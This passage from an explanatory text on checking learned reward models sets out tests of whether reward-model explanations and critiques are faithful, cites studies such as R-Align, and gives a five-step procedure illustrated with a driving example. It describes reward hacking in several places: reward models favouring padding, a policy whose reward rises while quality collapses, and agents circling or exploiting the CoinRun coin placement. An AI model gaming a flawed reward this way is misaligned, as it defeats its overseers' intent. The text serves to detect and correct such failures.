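More than half of the explanations failed, even when the explainer had been trained on this test. Some failures may come from the editing, since it is hard to change one property of a text and nothing else. But the test is also easy to pass. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass in both directions. The test also ignores the size of the change, so an explanation passes even if it accounts for only 0.1 of a 5-point gap.

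Explanations that pass these checks can help find flaws in a reward model. From 50 pairs, He and colleagues identified six suspicious features that one reward model favored, including padding and formal wording. They added these features to rejected responses and trained the model to keep scoring those responses lower. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from the extra data rather than the explanations.

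### Written reasons and human reasons

Most recent studies of reward models that write a critique before their verdict measure whether the critique agrees with human reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split people's explanations into separate points and counted how many each model's critique contained. The best of 19 models included only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's critiques contained almost half the share of human points that o3's did. In one example, people and o3 checked whether advertisements stayed under 100 characters, while o3-mini credited the response for merely claiming that they did.

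Training on verdicts alone made this worse. One model's share fell from 25% to 21%, and the proportion of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded agreement with human reasons, the first share rose to 37%.

A reward model that gives poor reasons for its verdicts may train a worse agent. *R-Align* compares two reward models that chose the better response about equally often on a standard benchmark (74.7% and 74.1%). When each was used to train the same language model, the reward kept rising in both cases, but the quality of the responses collapsed with the first reward model. That model had given unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for the second. Two models are too few to establish that unsound reasons caused the collapse. The second reward model also came from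 the same family as the language model it trained, and Malik and colleagues found that using different families can hurt training.

A model could list all the right points in its critique but reach its verdict on other grounds, so agreement with people does not show that the critique is faithful. *Judging the Justification* (2026) comes closer to testing faithfulness by checking whether a critique is valid and supports the verdict, without needing a human explanation for comparison. But a critique can support a verdict that it did not cause. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, therefore requires both a consistent argument and evidence that the stated reasoning influenced the answer. For a reward model, a tester could reverse a key claim in the critique and see whether the verdict changes. This would still test only the model's outward behaviour. According to the survey *Reward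 Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), no existing measure can directly verify that written reasoning reflects a model's internal computation.

### A checking procedure

The following checks start with those that take the least effort. Passing an early check doesn't make the later ones unnecessary, as the robot arm example with 97% accuracy showed.

1. Measure accuracy on held-out pairs. Keep whole clips out of training, because a model may recognise a clip it has already seen in another pair. Report safety-critical pairs separately, since errors on them cost more. With 100 test pairs, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so small differences between models mean little.

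2. Test pairs that differ in one feature. The score should fall when two steps on grass replace two on the road, and stay the same when only the scenery changes. Repeat this for every feature the model gives as a reason. It also helps to find how many extra tiles cancel out one step on grass, because the owner can check that number directly. For the "careful" owner it should be two.

3. Change the surroundings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recalls the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of fetching it. Moving the coin exposes the mistake. For the car, the equivalent is a mirrored track, a different starting direction or new colours. Train or plan afresh in each new setting, because an old policy may fail there even if the reward is right.

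4. Ask a second person to label the same pairs. Their disagreements show how much accuracy is possible. The DROPJ annotators agreed on 77% of the ordinary pairs, so a model with that accuracy does as well as another person would. On safety-critical pairs, where they almost always agreed, 77% would be alarming. A model trained on the second set of labels should also lead to similar driving.

5. Let an agent optimise the reward, and watch what it does. Use a simulator if mistakes could be dangerous, and repeat the training several times, since one good run may be luck. Numbers alone are not enough here. Bewley and colleagues had one tree with a mediocre score whose flights looked almost identical to those of the best model.

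If the agent behaves badly in the last check, the owner can help locate the fault by scoring the agent's drive and the demonstration with the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did with their failed and successful agents. If the bad drive scores higher, as the circling car does with 5 against clip B's 3, the reward model is wrong. The owner should then compare such drives with better ones and add those comparisons to the training data. If the demonstration scores higher, the reward has ranked these two drives correctly, and the fault is more likely in the agent's training, the planner or the world model.

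The result holds only for the optimiser that produced it. Anyone who uses the same reward model with a stronger search, such as one that goes beyond DROPJ's 15 simple plans, should repeat the last check first.
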